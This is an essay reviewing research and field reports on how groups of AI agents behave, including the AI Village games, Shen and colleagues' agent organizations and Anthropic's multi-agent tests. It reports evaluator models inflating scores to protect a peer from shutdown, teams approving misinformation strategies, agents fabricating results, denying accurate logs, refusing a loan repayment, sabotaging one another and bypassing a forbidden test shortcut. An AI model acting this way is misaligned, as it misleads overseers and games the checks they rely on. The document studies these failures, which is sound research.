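0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence

and put the highest results first. The program recommended 44 fake articles out of 50 and got 4.1 million views.

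This looks more like a misunderstanding than a decision to put revenue before truth. The team's formula does not include expected views, and the list did well only because the researchers had made fake articles popular. The formula would make sense for sorting suspicious articles for a fact-checker, and the agent that wrote it may have had a purpose like that in mind. Shen and colleagues say the mismatch arose because neither agent could see the other's work. The task supplied articles already labeled as true or fake, and running the program on them would have exposed the problem immediately.

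Most teams avoided such a crude mistake, but they built fewer safeguards than single agents did. Single agents combined a language model's judgment with fixed rules, such as removing articles with headlines in capital letters, in 30 of 50 runs, while teams relied on the language model alone in 37 of 50 runs.

*Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations*, an essay about a separate simulation, similarly reports that an organization of agents gradually produced false records, while a single agent in the same scenario, with the same random starting conditions, did not. Each agent's own steps in the organization were reasonable. The essay attributes the false records partly to later agents that kept to their job descriptions and did not question what they had inherited. It suggests giving one agent the job of keeping the shared record accurate, but the experiment did not test that.

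### Reviewers and objectors

The software team had a reviewer for every piece of work, but the reviews caught little. In one run of the news task, the agent in charge of the evaluation script devised a strategy that maximized misinformation. It asked the agent that had built the ranking engine to approve the strategy. The reviewer's own ranking algorithm was more balanced, but it approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict. Reviewers in other runs usually ran the existing tests and approved the work if it passed, much as ChatDev's reviewers approved a chess program because it compiled.

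This reviewer had already written a better solution and only had to compare it with the strategy it approved, so shared blind spots don't explain the approval. By contrast, Anthropic's Seymour Cash approved the onion contract because neither it nor Claudius knew the law. A reviewer built on a different model might also have approved the strategy if it had only run the tests. Shen and colleagues suggest that the reviewer's presence may also make the other agents less careful, as diffusion of responsibility would predict. They did not measure this effect, which would require comparing the same coder's work with and without a promised review.

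In the consultancy, agents did object, but their colleagues ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. The communications director, who wrote the proposal, then heard mostly from agents that were willing to continue. This makes the organization resemble Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy, in which a project goes ahead if any one reviewer accepts it. Suppose that each of six agents refuses a request 60% of the time, independently of the others:

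| Rule | Chance that the project goes ahead |
| --- | --- |
| One agent decides alone | 40% |
| One willing agent out of six is enough | 95% |
| All six must be willing | 0.4% |

Real organizations differ from this example because copies of one model tend to refuse the same requests, and one willing agent may not be able to produce a good proposal. But the example shows how copies of a model that usually refuses alone can form a team that hardly ever does. Requiring unanimity would lead the team to reject more good projects, as Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy does.

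Even the agents that saw a problem and stayed in the conversation rarely tried to block the plan. They added caveats to a colleague's unethical suggestion, and the final proposal contained both. Shen and colleagues think this happens because training models to be helpful inclines them to accommodate a colleague's request. The same inclination may explain why the Village's agents agreed to almost everything o3 asked.

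All of this comes from reading transcripts, which can suggest causes but can't establish how much each contributed. To test one cause, the researchers could have written the ethical constraint into every ticket and checked whether the gap shrank. They mention in the introduction that simple review-based remedies failed to close the gap in experiments, but neither the main text nor the appendices describe one. They leave monitor agents and organization-wide constraints to future work. The transcripts are good evidence that ordinary reviewers missed problems, but it is still unknown how well a reviewer would do if given the original request and explicitly told to check the finished work against it.

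### Ninety organizations

Shen and colleagues generated 90 versions of the consultancy to find out whether a better structure would help. The versions had between 3 and 16 agents and differed in their mix of roles and in who could email whom. Some were hierarchies, some sent everything through a central agent, some were flat, and some had random connections. The researchers also gave some agents prompts that encouraged them to ignore ethics.

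Structure made little difference, though hierarchies and organizations with a central agent scored slightly lower for both business value and ethics. Central managers reduced factual errors in Kim and colleagues' experiments, but a manager that notices contradictions between reports may still assign tasks without passing on their ethical conditions. The comparison was also a weak test of hierarchy, because a communications director wrote the final proposal in every organization, including the flat ones.

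The share of agents prompted to ignore ethics mattered more. A larger share lowered the ethics score and raised the business score. But for every organization that mixed these agents with ordinary ones, some other organization did better on both scores. A few agents told to ignore ethics could therefore make a proposal less ethical without making it proportionately more useful to the client.

Such prompts affected single agents differently in the two software tasks. In the news task, they made single agents recommend about as much misinformation as teams did. In the sepsis task, single agents still refused to send home patients whose lives were in danger, even with explicit permission, while teams were more willing to do so to save money. Dividing the work evidently weakened the model's tendency to protect patients' lives.

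Moving from a single agent to a software team had a larger effect than adding more agents to the team. With Opus 4.1, single agents scored about 0.95 for ethics, while teams of two, four and eight all scored between 0.75 and 0.85. This pattern may not hold for much larger groups. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) found that interaction can magnify individual models' biases, create new ones or reverse the models' preferences, and that these effects do not grow in proportion to the number of agents.

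### A newer model and other companies' models

Shen and colleagues repeated the comparison with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested specifically for safety in agentic work. The table gives the organizations' average score minus the single agents' average score. All scores are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
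| Consulting | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |
| News recommendations | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |

For consulting and sepsis treatment, the ethics gap nearly disappeared, along with most of the organizations' business advantage. This suggests that much of the earlier advantage came from doing things a single agent would not do. Despite the average results, a few Opus 4.5 organizations still produced proposals with very low ethics scores in the election task and in another about a car factory in Detroit.

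For news recommendations, Opus 4.5 raised the ethics scores of single agents and teams by the same amount, so the gap between them did not change. An Opus 4.5 team still scored about 0.07 higher for ethics than a single Opus 4.1 agent, so upgrading the model would have done more to address concerns about misinformation than replacing the team with one agent.

The difference may arise because an agent with better judgment can recognize a predatory loan from its own part of the work, whereas the news formula was wrong only in combination with what other agents had written. If so, better judgment in each agent would help less with the formula, because no agent saw the whole system. The sepsis gap closed even though a team of coders did that job too, which counts somewhat against this explanation. But an agent deciding whom to treat can see the danger to the patient directly.

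Models outside the Claude family showed no consistent gap between single agents and organizations. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much like Opus 4.1, but GPT-4.1 scored low for ethics both alone and in organizations, which left less room for a difference. Claude's constitution may also be the wrong standard for another company's models, so the researchers scored the GPT models again using criteria from OpenAI's published rules. Single agents and organizations then differed in only some scenarios, by 1.4 points for the bank loans and 0.3 for the company valuation. GPT-5 mini provides little evidence either way, because its organizations did badly as a result of agents often failing to send emails or formatting them incorrectly.

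The results support Shen and colleagues' limited claim that a model can behave well alone but worse in a team, so a developer can't assume that tests of one agent apply to a group. How much worse depends heavily on the model and the task. The newest model in the study, Opus 4.5, dates from November 2025, so the study doesn't show whether later models still have the gap.

### Reviews with consequences

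A reviewer that understands the work may still give a false assessment because of the consequences of an accurate one. In *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, researchers from UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz had models evaluate another agent whose work deserved a poor score. Company documents stated that a poor score would lead to that agent's shutdown. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that all seven models tested tended to protect the other agent, by inflating scores among other methods. A replication with five models, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, confirmed the direction of the effect but not its size. It also found that models were about as protective of a human employee who would be fired, so loyalty to other AI systems is probably not the cause. If the consequences distort the scores, a company could get more honest reviews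 by not telling the reviewing agent about them.

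## 2026: shared stories that resisted correction

In 2025, the AI Village's agents spent four days searching for a contact list that had never existed. In 2026 they had much better records of what had happened, but several false stories persisted after an agent or a staff member produced evidence against them.

By the time Kozobarich described the Village, it had grown to 27 agents working eight hours a day, and they could search its history. But they rarely used what they had written. They wrote onboarding guides without pointing new agents to them, and documented lessons that they later had to learn again. Kozobarich compares this with TerraLingua, a study of agents in a simulated world, where written records made information more stable only if later agents read and reworked them.

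### A game with saboteurs

From 5 to 13 March 2026, the Village's 12 agents built a browser-based role-playing game while some of them tried to sabotage it. AI Digest's *Develop a turn-based RPG together while voting out Easter Egg saboteurs!* (2026) gives the rules. Each morning, every agent privately rolled a die. Any agent that rolled a 1 was a saboteur for the day and had to slip "Easter eggs" (any recognizable reference to an egg) into the game. The others had to build the game and keep the eggs out.

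An agent could call a meeting if three others agreed. The group then had five minutes to discuss its suspicions and vote, and the agent with the most votes had to leave until the next day. Agents revealed their roles only at the end of the day.

Twelve dice produce an average of two saboteurs a day, and none on about one day in nine. An agent picked at random would be innocent five times out of six, so the group needed good evidence before removing anyone.

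### A hidden message in the indentation

GPT-5 had technical problems on the first day and said little, which made the other agents wary of it. Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* reports that by the second day DeepSeek-V3.2 was convinced that GPT-5 was a saboteur. It converted the irregular spacing in a badly indented script by GPT-5 into the letters E and G, and took the result, EGGEEEGEEGGEEG, for a possible secret signature. The other agents agreed, and the vote against GPT-5 was unanimous. GPT-5 was apologetic, although it was never a saboteur in the game.

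The supposed signature was almost worthless as evidence. If somebody flips a coin 14 times and writes E for heads and G for tails, "EGG" appears somewhere in the sequence 90% of the time. If the pattern also counts with the letters swapped, the figure is 99.8%. So even if every saboteur's code contained the pattern, finding it in GPT-5's script would raise the chance of guilt only from 17% to 18%. The agents could have discovered how common the pattern was by converting the spacing in one of their own scripts to letters.

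A few days later the same group voted unanimously again and was right. Claude Opus 4.5 had added an item called "farmFreshOmelet" to the game, and an automated scanner flagged the word "omelet". Every agent could see that word in the code, whereas in GPT-5's case they could see nothing without DeepSeek's decoding, so the other votes added no evidence beyond DeepSeek's opinion.

The scanner later led the agents to a new false belief. They had extended it to cover more than 45 banned words, and on the last day they repeatedly announced a "perfect defense" because it found nothing. But the scanner looked for words, so it missed an egg that Claude Opus 4.6 had drawn on the screen with a few numbers in the styling code. The agents learned about the egg only when Opus 4.6 told them at the end of the day.

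AI Digest reports that two eggs got through in more than 300 proposed code changes. The true number is at least three, because its profile of the agent Opus 4.5 (Claude Code) describes another, a cockatrice, that reviewers let through on 6 March. The agent later confessed and removed it. Even so, a scanner and required reviews kept out most of the sabotage, a much better record than the agents' votes against GPT-5 would suggest.

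### A confession that the group stopped believing

Kozobarich describes a day when Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned in a routine progress update in the chat that it had rolled a 1 and was a saboteur. Opus 4.5 noticed at once, but Sonnet 4.5 denied having revealed anything. When Opus 4.6 then produced the timestamped logs, Sonnet 4.5 replied that the others were confusing its private memory with the public chat: "Internal memory ≠ chat messages."

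That is true in general but was false in this case. Still, other agents began to doubt the logs, and some could not find the message. Opus 4.5, which had been right, apologized for "amplifying unverified information". It had done something similar in November 2025, when it accepted Sonnet 4.5's false accusation that it had invented a reply on Substack.

Sonnet 4.5 may have been playing the game well, since a saboteur was supposed to hide its role, or it may have been sincere. Each agent had to note its role privately in its memory file, so Sonnet 4.5 could see that it had written the confession there and might not have known that it had also posted it. AI Digest's *Claude Sonnet 4.5* reports that the model often relied on incorrect notes in its memory.

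The other agents also had some excuse for their doubts. A real message can drop out of an agent's prompt once it is no longer recent. The game also forbade them to look for saboteurs on the Village's website, where viewers could see everything, and any agent that produced logs might have been a saboteur itself. But nobody gave a reason to think these particular logs were wrong, and Sonnet 4.5's denial was enough to make the group less sure of an accurate record.

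### A verdict that outlasted its reason

On another day the group removed Opus 4.5 (Claude Code) after a technical failure that looked suspicious. The next day a staff member told the agents that the failure had been real. They acknowledged this but decided their vote should stand. One recorded in its memory that the removed agent had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

Letting the vote stand did little harm, since a removal lasted only for the day. The note could do more damage because it described a technical fault as a lie, and an agent that read it weeks later would see no sign that staff had said otherwise.

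The agents also had evidence of their own for the staff's version. AI Digest's profile describes an agent that Google's sign-in page had blocked for hours at a time. GitHub, the site where the agents shared code, had hidden this agent's contributions from everyone else, so the other agents had spent weeks copying its work by hand. But the same agent had hidden the cockatrice, so if the vote came after that, the others had a reason to distrust it, though not the staff.

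Kozobarich says that the agents usually accept corrections from people, but have difficulty when a correction contradicts the group's recorded history. The 2025 case of the missing document, in which agents interpreted a correction as gaslighting, fits that description. In the milder case of Claude Code's removal, the agents did not dispute what the staff told them, but the correction did not replace the story in at least one memory file.

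### A loan of play money

In July 2026, AI Digest gave each agent its own goal. Opus 4.6's was to maximize its mana, the play money that people bet on the forecasting site Manifold. It started with 500 mana and accepted a loan of 5,000 that Opus 4.5 had helped arrange. On 5 August it said, "I absolutely intend to repay." On 7 August it refused to repay, and it later bet on Manifold that it would not.

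AI Digest's profile of Opus 4.6 confirms those facts. The details come from *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions* by floomf2653, one reader of the Village who went through the recordings and linked to them. The account gives one date as 5 August, but its links point to 6 August. With that corrected, the order of events is consistent. Times are Pacific.

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 6 August, about 11:50 am | Opus 4.6 realizes that the loan is due the next day, that its mana is tied up in bets, and that it may have to sell at a loss |
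| 1:55 pm | Somebody breaks into its Manifold account and sends away most of the available mana |
| 2:24 pm | A user asks Opus 4.5 to tell Opus 4.6 to send all its mana to the lender; Opus 4.6 refuses to act on a relayed message |
| 3:24 pm | GLM-5.2 tells the group that this is a "coordinated 3-party pressure campaign" |
| 3:57 pm | Opus 4.6 rewrites an instruction in its memory file: where it used to tell itself to ignore spam, it now tells itself to ignore all pressure from the "loan campaign" |
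| 7 August, 9:42 am | Opus 4.5 finds a message it sent the day before and suspects that somebody impersonated it |
| 12:07 pm | Opus 4.6 says it will not repay even if somebody gives it the full amount |

The trouble had started with an ordinary hallucination. Opus 4.6 believed that the tennis player Jannik Sinner had won two Grand Slam titles, bet heavily on him, and found out too late that he had not won them.

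### Why the agents were suspicious

According to AI Digest, the break-in was real, and the intruder took 1,765 mana after finding the account's access token in a publicly readable file. The mana was back within 11 minutes, and the intruder may have meant only to expose the weakness, but the agents did not know that at the time. Half an hour later, a message arrived through a third party asking Opus 4.6 to send everything it had to one account. Opus 4.6 sensibly refused and asked the sender to get in touch directly.

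GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, went further and told the group that the lender, the user who had relayed the request and a third person were working together. Its goal was to maximize the wellbeing of AI systems, and it kept a numbered list of behavior patterns. It filed the requests under "Pattern 14", its label for attempts to manipulate agents, and had counted 58 instances by mid-afternoon.

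The people making the same demand may have coordinated, but they did not need to, since they shared an interest in it. Opus 4.6 owed the money, the lender wanted it back, and many of the others had bet on whether it would pay. Agents in earlier cases had mistaken copies of one claim for independent confirmations. GLM-5.2 may have made the opposite mistake by treating separate people as a single opponent.

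Opus 4.6 could simply have compared the account named in a payment request with the account that had lent it the mana. If they matched, the payment would have gone to the right place, regardless of who sent the request or why.

The new line in Opus 4.6's memory made the mistake hard to undo. An agent can correct a false date in its memory when it reads a message with the right one, but Opus 4.6 had told itself to ignore pressure about the loan, so it would discard any message explaining why it should repay, even a friendly one. Users later suggested ways Opus 4.6 could make money by repaying, but it did not act on them.

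### Whether the label changed the decision

In floomf2653's view, the break-in led directly to GLM-5.2's warning, which led to the refusal. The timing supports this. At midday on 6 August, Opus 4.6 was still considering selling its bets to raise the money, and it sent the lender 100 mana as a sign of good faith. Its position hardened only after the warning.

But Opus 4.6 gave another reason for refusing, that repayment would "directly contradict my goal". An agent told to collect mana has a reason to keep a loan even if nobody pressures it, and that reason became urgent on the day the loan was due. Opus 4.6's bet against its own repayment also looks more like an attempt to profit than a sign that it feared manipulation.

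Its reasoning was not very good even on those terms. It said that paying back 5,150 mana would "gut my balance" even if a user sent it the full amount first. In that case its balance would not have changed, though it would have been richer if it had kept the gift.

The two causes may have acted together. The story of a pressure campaign suited all three agents, because it gave Opus 4.6 a respectable reason to keep the mana and GLM-5.2 a wellbeing case to look after. It also gave Opus 4.5, whose goal was to attract subscribers to its Substack, material for a post about an AI that said no. To separate the causes, AI Digest would have to restart Opus 4.6 several times from its memory of 6 August, with and without GLM-5.2's warnings.

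### An impersonation that did not happen

On the afternoon of the break-in, Opus 4.5 had messaged a user who was following the case, passing on the request to send the mana to the lender. It then told two other users that Opus 4.6 had refused, but forgot to tell this one. So the next morning, the last messages in its conversation with that user appeared to show Opus 4.5 urging repayment, while its memory described such requests as a hostile campaign. Opus 4.5 thought, "I don't remember sending those specific messages," and concluded that somebody had got into its account.

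Opus 4.5's memory file held only a summary of the previous day, so forgetting was by far the more likely explanation. It had also made this mistake before, over the Substack reply. Suspecting another intrusion was not absurd, because an intruder had used a colleague's account less than a day earlier, but Opus 4.5 should have checked the previous afternoon's record before announcing one.

GLM-5.2 accepted the announcement, and the impersonation became instance 66 of Pattern 14. A false alarm that the pattern had helped cause now counted as evidence for it. AI Digest's *GLM-5.2* describes an agent that is careful about small facts and retracts its errors in public, but finds it hard to question the larger project. That fits this case, because GLM-5.2 quoted real messages but interpreted them in a doubtful way.

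### Gifts, threats or requests

The agents also reinterpreted the users' payments. After the break-in, one user sent 5,000 mana to Opus 4.6 and dozens of others sent 10 each. At first the agents saw these payments as part of the pressure campaign. Three of them later drafted an article that called the same payments "community repair", a spontaneous effort to make up for the theft.

Neither description was right, according to floomf2653. Manifold charges 10 mana to send a message with a payment, and the messages, including the one that came with 5,000 mana, asked Opus 4.6 to repay the loan. By the agents' own figures, Opus 4.6 then had more than 5,800 mana, so it could have repaid 5,150 and kept at least 650, more than it had started with.

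Evidence eventually corrected parts of the story. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.5* mentions that a reader disputed the impersonation. In November, Opus 4.6 found the episode in the Village's history and wrote a plain account. But AI Digest's summary of those months, written by Claude Sonnet 5.5, still gives the agents' version, describing the payments as "spontaneous community donations".

### A grading check that did not exist

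A month before the loan dispute, a much larger group of agents acted on a false belief. OpenAI was testing them on security tasks, and they had made message boards for themselves. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization whose chief scientist took part in an investigation, puts the total at about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* summarizes the investigators' findings. After reading a paper about the test, the agents decided that the grader would study the record of their work and reject a correct answer if they had reached it in the wrong way. They called agents that had already seen such an answer "poisoned" and urged them to sacrifice their own attempts for experiments that might help the rest. OpenAI ran no such check, and said the effort did not improve the agents' scores. Like the Heifer claim, the belief began with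 a real document that the agents overinterpreted, and hundreds of them then planned around it. The investigators used other AI agents to read the transcripts and found that these often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, so such reviewers might pass on a false belief too.

### Errors that the village did catch

Most mistakes in the Village did not turn into sagas like this. In September 2026, DeepSeek-V3.2 reported seven nonexistent comments while running a campaign on GitHub. One of its tools had failed without an error message, and DeepSeek had made up the results. After Claude Opus 4.8 discovered this, DeepSeek lowered its rating of its own campaign from 98.2 to about 30. *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident* reports that DeepSeek had the highest detected rate of duping other agents in the Village, so the other agents had good reason to check its claims.

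GLM-5.2 caught a wrong number for a crisis hotline. DeepSeek claimed that its crops in an online farming game had vanished, then retracted the claim 12 minutes later. In each of these cases, an agent could check the claim against a number, a comment or a field of crops. The agents had nothing similar to check when the question was whether three people were conspiring over the loan. In the saboteur game, they had the right page in front of them, but a confident colleague talked them out of believing it.

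## August 2026: whether newer models weigh one another's claims better

During the saboteur game, the Village's agents trusted a colleague too much when they accepted a worthless clue against GPT-5, and they trusted the evidence too little when they came to doubt an accurate log. In August 2026, Anthropic published *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, which tests several generations of its Claude models for both kinds of mistake.

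### One liar among four informants

In the informant test, a listening agent makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it can't observe. Four scripted informants each report part of the truth, and their reports partly overlap. One informant lies at a fixed rate about things that matter to the decision. Nobody warns the listener, but a lie will eventually contradict an honest report.

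Anthropic compared the models with two simple rules. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports, even when they conflict. "Learn who lies" ignores an informant's reports once two other informants have contradicted them. In an invented example, the listener knows that traffic on the coast road moves at 35 miles an hour. Two honest informants report 30 for the mountain road, and the liar reports 60. "Trust everyone" averages these to 40 and picks the mountain road, even though it is slower. "Learn who lies" discards the 60 once it has identified the liar, and picks the coast road.

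As the liar lied more often, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to about 0.62, while Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85. Guessing between the two routes would score 0.5. Newer models generally performed more like a listener that detects every lie, and this order held in four scenarios. Mythos 5's accuracy hardly depended on how often the liar lied, so most of its mistakes probably came from something other than the lies, such as gaps in the honest reports.

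The test also applies to an unreliable colleague such as o3, since the listener sees only the reports and not the motive. But the honest informants in the test never repeat the lie, whereas three agents in the Village copied o3's contact list into their own memory files. A listener that applied "learn who lies" there would have found that o3 agreed with everybody, and would have stopped trusting anyone who denied that the list existed. The LessWrong post *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent* also objects that the test has only four sources and no liars who support one another. It suggests using 30 to 50 sources and letting a growing share of them tell the same false story, and it predicts that accuracy will collapse once that share is large enough. The contact list showed that sources can repeat the same false story without conspiring.

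### Facts that only one agent has

Anthropic's other test of trust was a hidden profile, in which the shared facts favor the wrong option. Four agents discussed two options in scenarios such as hiring, investing or buying property, and then voted. The test ran for 400 episodes per model.

The right option won a majority in about 85% of episodes with Mythos 5, compared with 17% to 36% with the other models. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time.

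If each agent had voted by tossing a coin, the right option would have won at least three of the four votes in 5 cases out of 16, or 31%. Most of these models therefore did about as well as chance or worse. People have done no better in some experiments, such as *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, where the paid groups chose the best candidate less often than they would have by guessing.

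Anthropic writes that performance on this test rises with a model's intelligence, but the scores look more like a jump than a gradual rise, because no model scored between 36% and 85%. All the models could easily solve the problem alone, so Mythos 5 must have been better either at bringing up private facts or at acting on a colleague's, though Anthropic doesn't say which.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, separated these two skills in older models, testing 15 models on 65 hidden profiles. Groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents given all the facts.

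In one of their tasks, four agents have to choose where to evacuate people. All of them know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, and that West City and East Town have supplies or shelter ready. One agent also knows that the river has risen almost to the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Together, these facts rule out the bridge. A third agent knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a fire has stopped the truck. Each fact seems minor until somebody combines it with another, so an agent has little reason to insist on the one it has.

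Li and colleagues tried several remedies with GPT-4.1 on three of the tasks:

| Change to the discussion | Right answers |
| --- | --- |
| None | 23.3% |
| One agent summarizes what the others have said | 10.0% |
| Prompts tell the agents that their information may differ | 36.7% |
| Prompts tell the agents to share everything | 46.7% |
| One of the four agents argues against the others | 49.2% |
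| Three of the four argue against the others | 24.2% |
| Every agent must state all its facts before the discussion | 96.7% |

GPT-4.1 could use the facts once they were in the chat, so its groups failed mainly because the agents didn't mention them. Summaries didn't help because they could only repeat what the agents had already said. One dissenter kept the group from settling too early, but groups with three dissenters struggled to agree.

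Li and colleagues also gave these three tasks to people. Human groups chose correctly 38.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts from the start. GPT-4.1 did better than people when it had all the facts (73.3%) but worse in groups (23.3%). Mythos 5's 85% is far above the human groups' score and close to the 83% that Stasser and Titus's students achieved when everybody had read everything. But those students chose among three candidates instead of two, and Anthropic reports no results for human groups on its scenarios.

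### Suspicion moves the errors

A claim that only one colleague makes is likely to be false in the informant test and true in the hidden-profile test. Suppose an agent accepts such claims with probability *a*, regardless of their content. It then judges a share *a* of the true claims correctly and a share 1 − *a* of the false ones. If a prompt makes the agent more suspicious and lowers *a* from 60% to 30%, the agent will correctly reject 70% of false claims instead of 40%, but accept only 30% of true ones instead of 60%. If half of these claims are true, the agent is right half the time whatever the value of *a*.

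To improve on both tests, an agent has to accept true lone claims more often than false ones, and the content of the claims can help it do so. The lying informant contradicts what others have reported about the same road, while the agent that knows about the dam contradicts only the conclusion the others drew without that information. Likewise, if the supplier had emailed "six weeks" to two agents in the furniture shop, a third agent's "ten days" would deserve little weight. If only one agent had written to the supplier, its report should outweigh those of three colleagues who had read the spreadsheet.

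Mythos 5 did best on both tests. Extra suspicion alone could not explain this, so the model must have had some way to distinguish the two situations.

An agent that can't tell whether a claim is true can check it, but checking also takes resources. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven models 324 scenarios with an imperfect partner. Each scenario required three decisions, such as whether to delegate, verify or help. They fixed the partner's reliability and the price of every action, so they could calculate the best choice at each step.

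| Model | All three decisions correct | Bought a check that cost more than it was worth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 of 32 cases |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 of 32 cases |

(A dash means the study's main discussion gives no separate count for that model.) In one scenario, every model except Sol bought a test of a junior colleague that cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046. Some models also skipped checks that were worth buying, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in 8 of 42 cases.

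Needless checks are a real fault, but its size depends on the prices that Chu and Huang chose. In most of the Village's episodes, a check meant opening a form or rereading an email, which took very little time compared with four days of searching. Chu and Huang's models also had an easier task in one respect, because they were told in the prompt how reliable the partner was likely to be, whereas Anthropic's listener had to discover that anything was wrong.

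### Eighteen branches with one name

Copies of one model often do the same thing even when they have many options. In an early version of a game-building trial at Anthropic, 30 agents started at the same moment, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) called "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", though nobody had suggested a subject. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each build something impressive, more than half wrote either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Although the agents could talk to one another, those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

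These cases show that identical prompts and training can make supposedly separate choices almost redundant. They don't measure how often copies of a model are wrong together, because choosing the same branch name isn't an error. Similar choices did more harm when agents had to share a computer system with limited capacity. Each agent tried to get its jobs through by sending requests up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

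Anthropic expects agents in the world to vary more, since they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models. In a September 2026 experiment, copies of a model started with different opinions, and most still ended up in agreement. Tengfei Shao (2026), who describes the experiment in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, used 100 recorded discussions in which people had to decide which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Shao gave each person's initial answer to an agent running DeepSeek's V4 Flash model, then let the agents discuss the puzzle.

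Of the 45 human groups in which every person spoke, 51.1% ended with everyone giving the same answer. The agents did so in 85.2% of cases in the model's ordinary mode and 95.6% in its reasoning mode, in which it works through the problem before answering. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with words such as "maple" and "lantern", 98.7% of the groups in reasoning mode still agreed, but three quarters of those agreed on a wrong answer.

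Conversation explains much of the agreement in ordinary mode, where the share of unanimous groups fell from 87% to 31% when Shao hid the agents' messages from one another. In reasoning mode it fell only from 100% to 91%, so those agents mostly worked out the same answer separately. Their unanimity was therefore little better evidence than one agent's answer. But Shao ran this comparison only on the original cards, so the wrong agreement on the reworded ones may have arisen differently.

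### A chief executive for the game builders

Anthropic's game-building trial also tested whether a manager agent would help. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy browser game. One version of the prompt told them to form teams, and a second specified the teams, such as programmers, artists and play testers. The third made one agent CEO and told the others to take assignments from it.

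The choice of prompt made little difference. All the games were bad, with confusing interfaces and a pace no human player could follow. The trial is therefore a weak test of hierarchy, since a manager could have prevented some mistakes and still ended up with a bad game. The result is still consistent with Shen and colleagues' finding that organizational structure mattered little in their consultancy.

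The choice of model mattered more. In groups of 80, agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but few were accepted into the game, often because they conflicted with one another. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on the same files and got most of their changes accepted. As with Clothius in Project Vend, separate responsibilities prevented conflicts, but an agent that never opens another agent's files won't find the mistakes in them.

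### Whether better models are enough

Anthropic concluded that coordination "doesn't naturally emerge from stronger intelligence" or from aligning each agent individually. Every model it tested understood in the abstract that sources have their own interests and that consensus may not be evidence, but the models were not inclined to act on this without a prompt.

FutureSearch, which tests models on forecasting questions, gives an example. On 6 October 2025, President Trump announced he was cutting off all diplomatic contact with Venezuela. Claude Opus 4.6, using only research from that month, gave a 10% chance that either government would confirm direct contact by the end of the year. Trump phoned President Maduro 46 days after the announcement. FutureSearch considers the forecast an example of gullibility that smart people almost never show, though one surprise can't prove that 10% was wrong.

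Anthropic's best argument comes from a test of conflicting goals. Three copies of a model each had instructions to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew about the others. With every model, the agents quickly concluded that the others were obstructing them on purpose, much as GLM-5.2 took separate requests to repay a loan for a campaign. They then began to sabotage one another's work. Mythos Preview often locked the other copies out before looking for a compromise, and Anthropic points out that a more capable model can take such steps faster.

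Even so, newer models mostly did better in the same article's tests. Mythos 5 did best in both tests of trust, and in the test of conflicting goals its agents reached a truce in 98% of 120 runs. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or with no settlement. Other evidence points the same way. Tekofsky wrote that the Village's late-2025 agents tended to be more truthful and to stay on task longer than the early ones, and that GPT-5.2 had not shown o3's habit of inventing resources. With Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap between single agents and organizations nearly disappeared in two of three kinds of task.

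The two positions are compatible if the improvement came from training models to work with others rather than from greater intelligence. In that case, Anthropic's claim that these failures won't go away on their own would still hold, even though a user who replaced an old model with a new one would see many of them disappear. Anthropic doesn't explain what made Mythos 5 better.

Newer models don't all share the improvement. In Chu and Huang's scenarios, GPT-6 Luna did worse than the earlier-generation GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two may differ in more than age. A November experiment also found large differences between models. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026), Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School gave coding agents tasks with a defective automated test, which they could report but were told not to bypass. In one experiment, 94% of agents that had seen a colleague's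 accepted shortcut broke the rule themselves, compared with 4% of those that had seen only legitimate work. Claude Opus 5.5 saw such a shortcut in 84 trials and spotted the defect every time.

The colleague's success made the shortcut look allowed, though copying a shortcut differs from believing a false claim. Rejection by a reviewing agent only partly corrected that impression. After the reviewer had turned down almost every improper solution, 59 of 172 agents (34%) still broke the rule.

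Better judgment can't recover information that a message leaves out. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes one agent that knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another that knows which one the warehouse delivered. Asked for the probability that the two match, each correctly answers 50%. No manager, however intelligent, can tell from those two answers whether the connectors match, but it could if each agent reported the name of the connector it knew about.

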